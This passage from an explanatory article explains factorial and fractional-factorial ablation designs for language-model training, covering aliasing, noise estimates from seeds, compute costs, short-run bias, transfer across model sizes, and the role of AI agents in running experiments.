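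A larger design can alias the effects of interest with interactions that are less likely to be large. Sengupta tested five changes to small language models with about 51 million active parameters, running 16 of the 32 possible combinations with two seeds each. These were all the combinations with an odd number of changes, so the effect of each change is aliased with the four-way interaction of the others, and each two-way interaction is aliased with the three-way interaction of the remaining changes. Three-way and four-way interactions are often small, so it is reasonable to assume that they are small here, but the 16 combinations can't confirm it.

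| Change | Average effect on loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | −0.098 |
| Muon optimiser | −0.051 |
| Hybrid that replaces most attention layers | −0.037 |
| Extra normalisation | −0.019 |
| Gate on the attention output | +0.002 |

The margin of error is about 0.004, so every change except the gate helped on average. The gains mostly add up, with some overlap. If three-way interactions are negligible, Muon lowers the loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid and 0.038 with it. The expert layers tripled the model's total parameter count, which may explain part of their lead.

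The gate is like A and B in the example. Added alone to the baseline, it lowered the loss by 0.019 in the one seed tested, but it had no effect when averaged over the 16 combinations. The model with all five changes had the lowest loss. It is unknown whether that model would do better without the gate, because the selection included only combinations with an odd number of changes, and removing the gate leaves four. Testing that one additional configuration would answer the question.

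The second seed was also useful. With only one run per combination, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects themselves, and the estimate was nearly six times too high. At that noise level, the effect of normalisation and all the interactions looked like chance.

### What it costs

Li's training runs used about one GPU-hour each on average, while each of Khatri and colleagues' ablations took 16,000. A two-by-two design with 8 runs per cell needs 32 runs, which would take about 32 GPU-hours at Li's average and 512,000 at Khatri and colleagues' scale. This is why most factorial experiments use small models or short runs.

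Short runs can exaggerate a setting's effect. Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, tested five training settings in 16 of 32 possible combinations, with time limits of 2, 5 and 10 minutes. Doubling the batch size, the amount of data per update, worsened the model's score by 0.185 in two minutes, 0.082 in five and 0.035 in ten. Larger batches presumably hurt because they allow fewer updates in a fixed time. Another setting seemed to matter in the two-minute screen, which used one seed, but had no clear effect in the longer runs, which used five seeds. The study also tried random search, which found good recipes in the same space, but its results couldn't be used to identify which settings had made them good.

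Whether results carry over to larger models depends on the ingredient. Yin's recipe raised correct refusals by 53 points at 7 billion parameters, 75 at 14 billion and 74 at 32 billion, so a test on the smallest model would have correctly predicted an increase at the larger sizes. But Wang's extra training was harmless at 4 billion parameters and risky at 8 billion, and Li's ranking of algorithms reversed between sizes. Small models are a fair test of behaviour they already show, such as refusing plainly dangerous requests, but testing on them reveals little about an ingredient that relies on abilities they lack, as Kundu and colleagues' general principle did.

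The developer in the example could therefore run the full design at two small sizes and look for effects that change between them. At full size, the chatbots with neither change and with both already exist, so two more training runs complete the table. With one run per cell and $\sigma = 2$, the interaction has a standard error of 4 points. An overlap of 10 points would stand out, but a 2-point removal effect wouldn't. The least reliable input is $\sigma$, which the developer would have to estimate from the smaller models. In Li's repaired runs, the spread for DPO was 0.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 at 3 billion, although the second figure comes from only two seeds.

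AI agents have reduced the labour of planning, coding and watching experiments. In July 2025, the best system tested in *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) could name only 45% of the ablations that researchers had included in their own papers. Agents have since become part of daily research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company's supply of computation had also grown a lot, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the experiments were ablations. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

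Agents don't shorten the training runs themselves, and idle chips are rare. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, about 85% of the freed computation went to training other models. A full-size ablation still competes with new experiments for chips.
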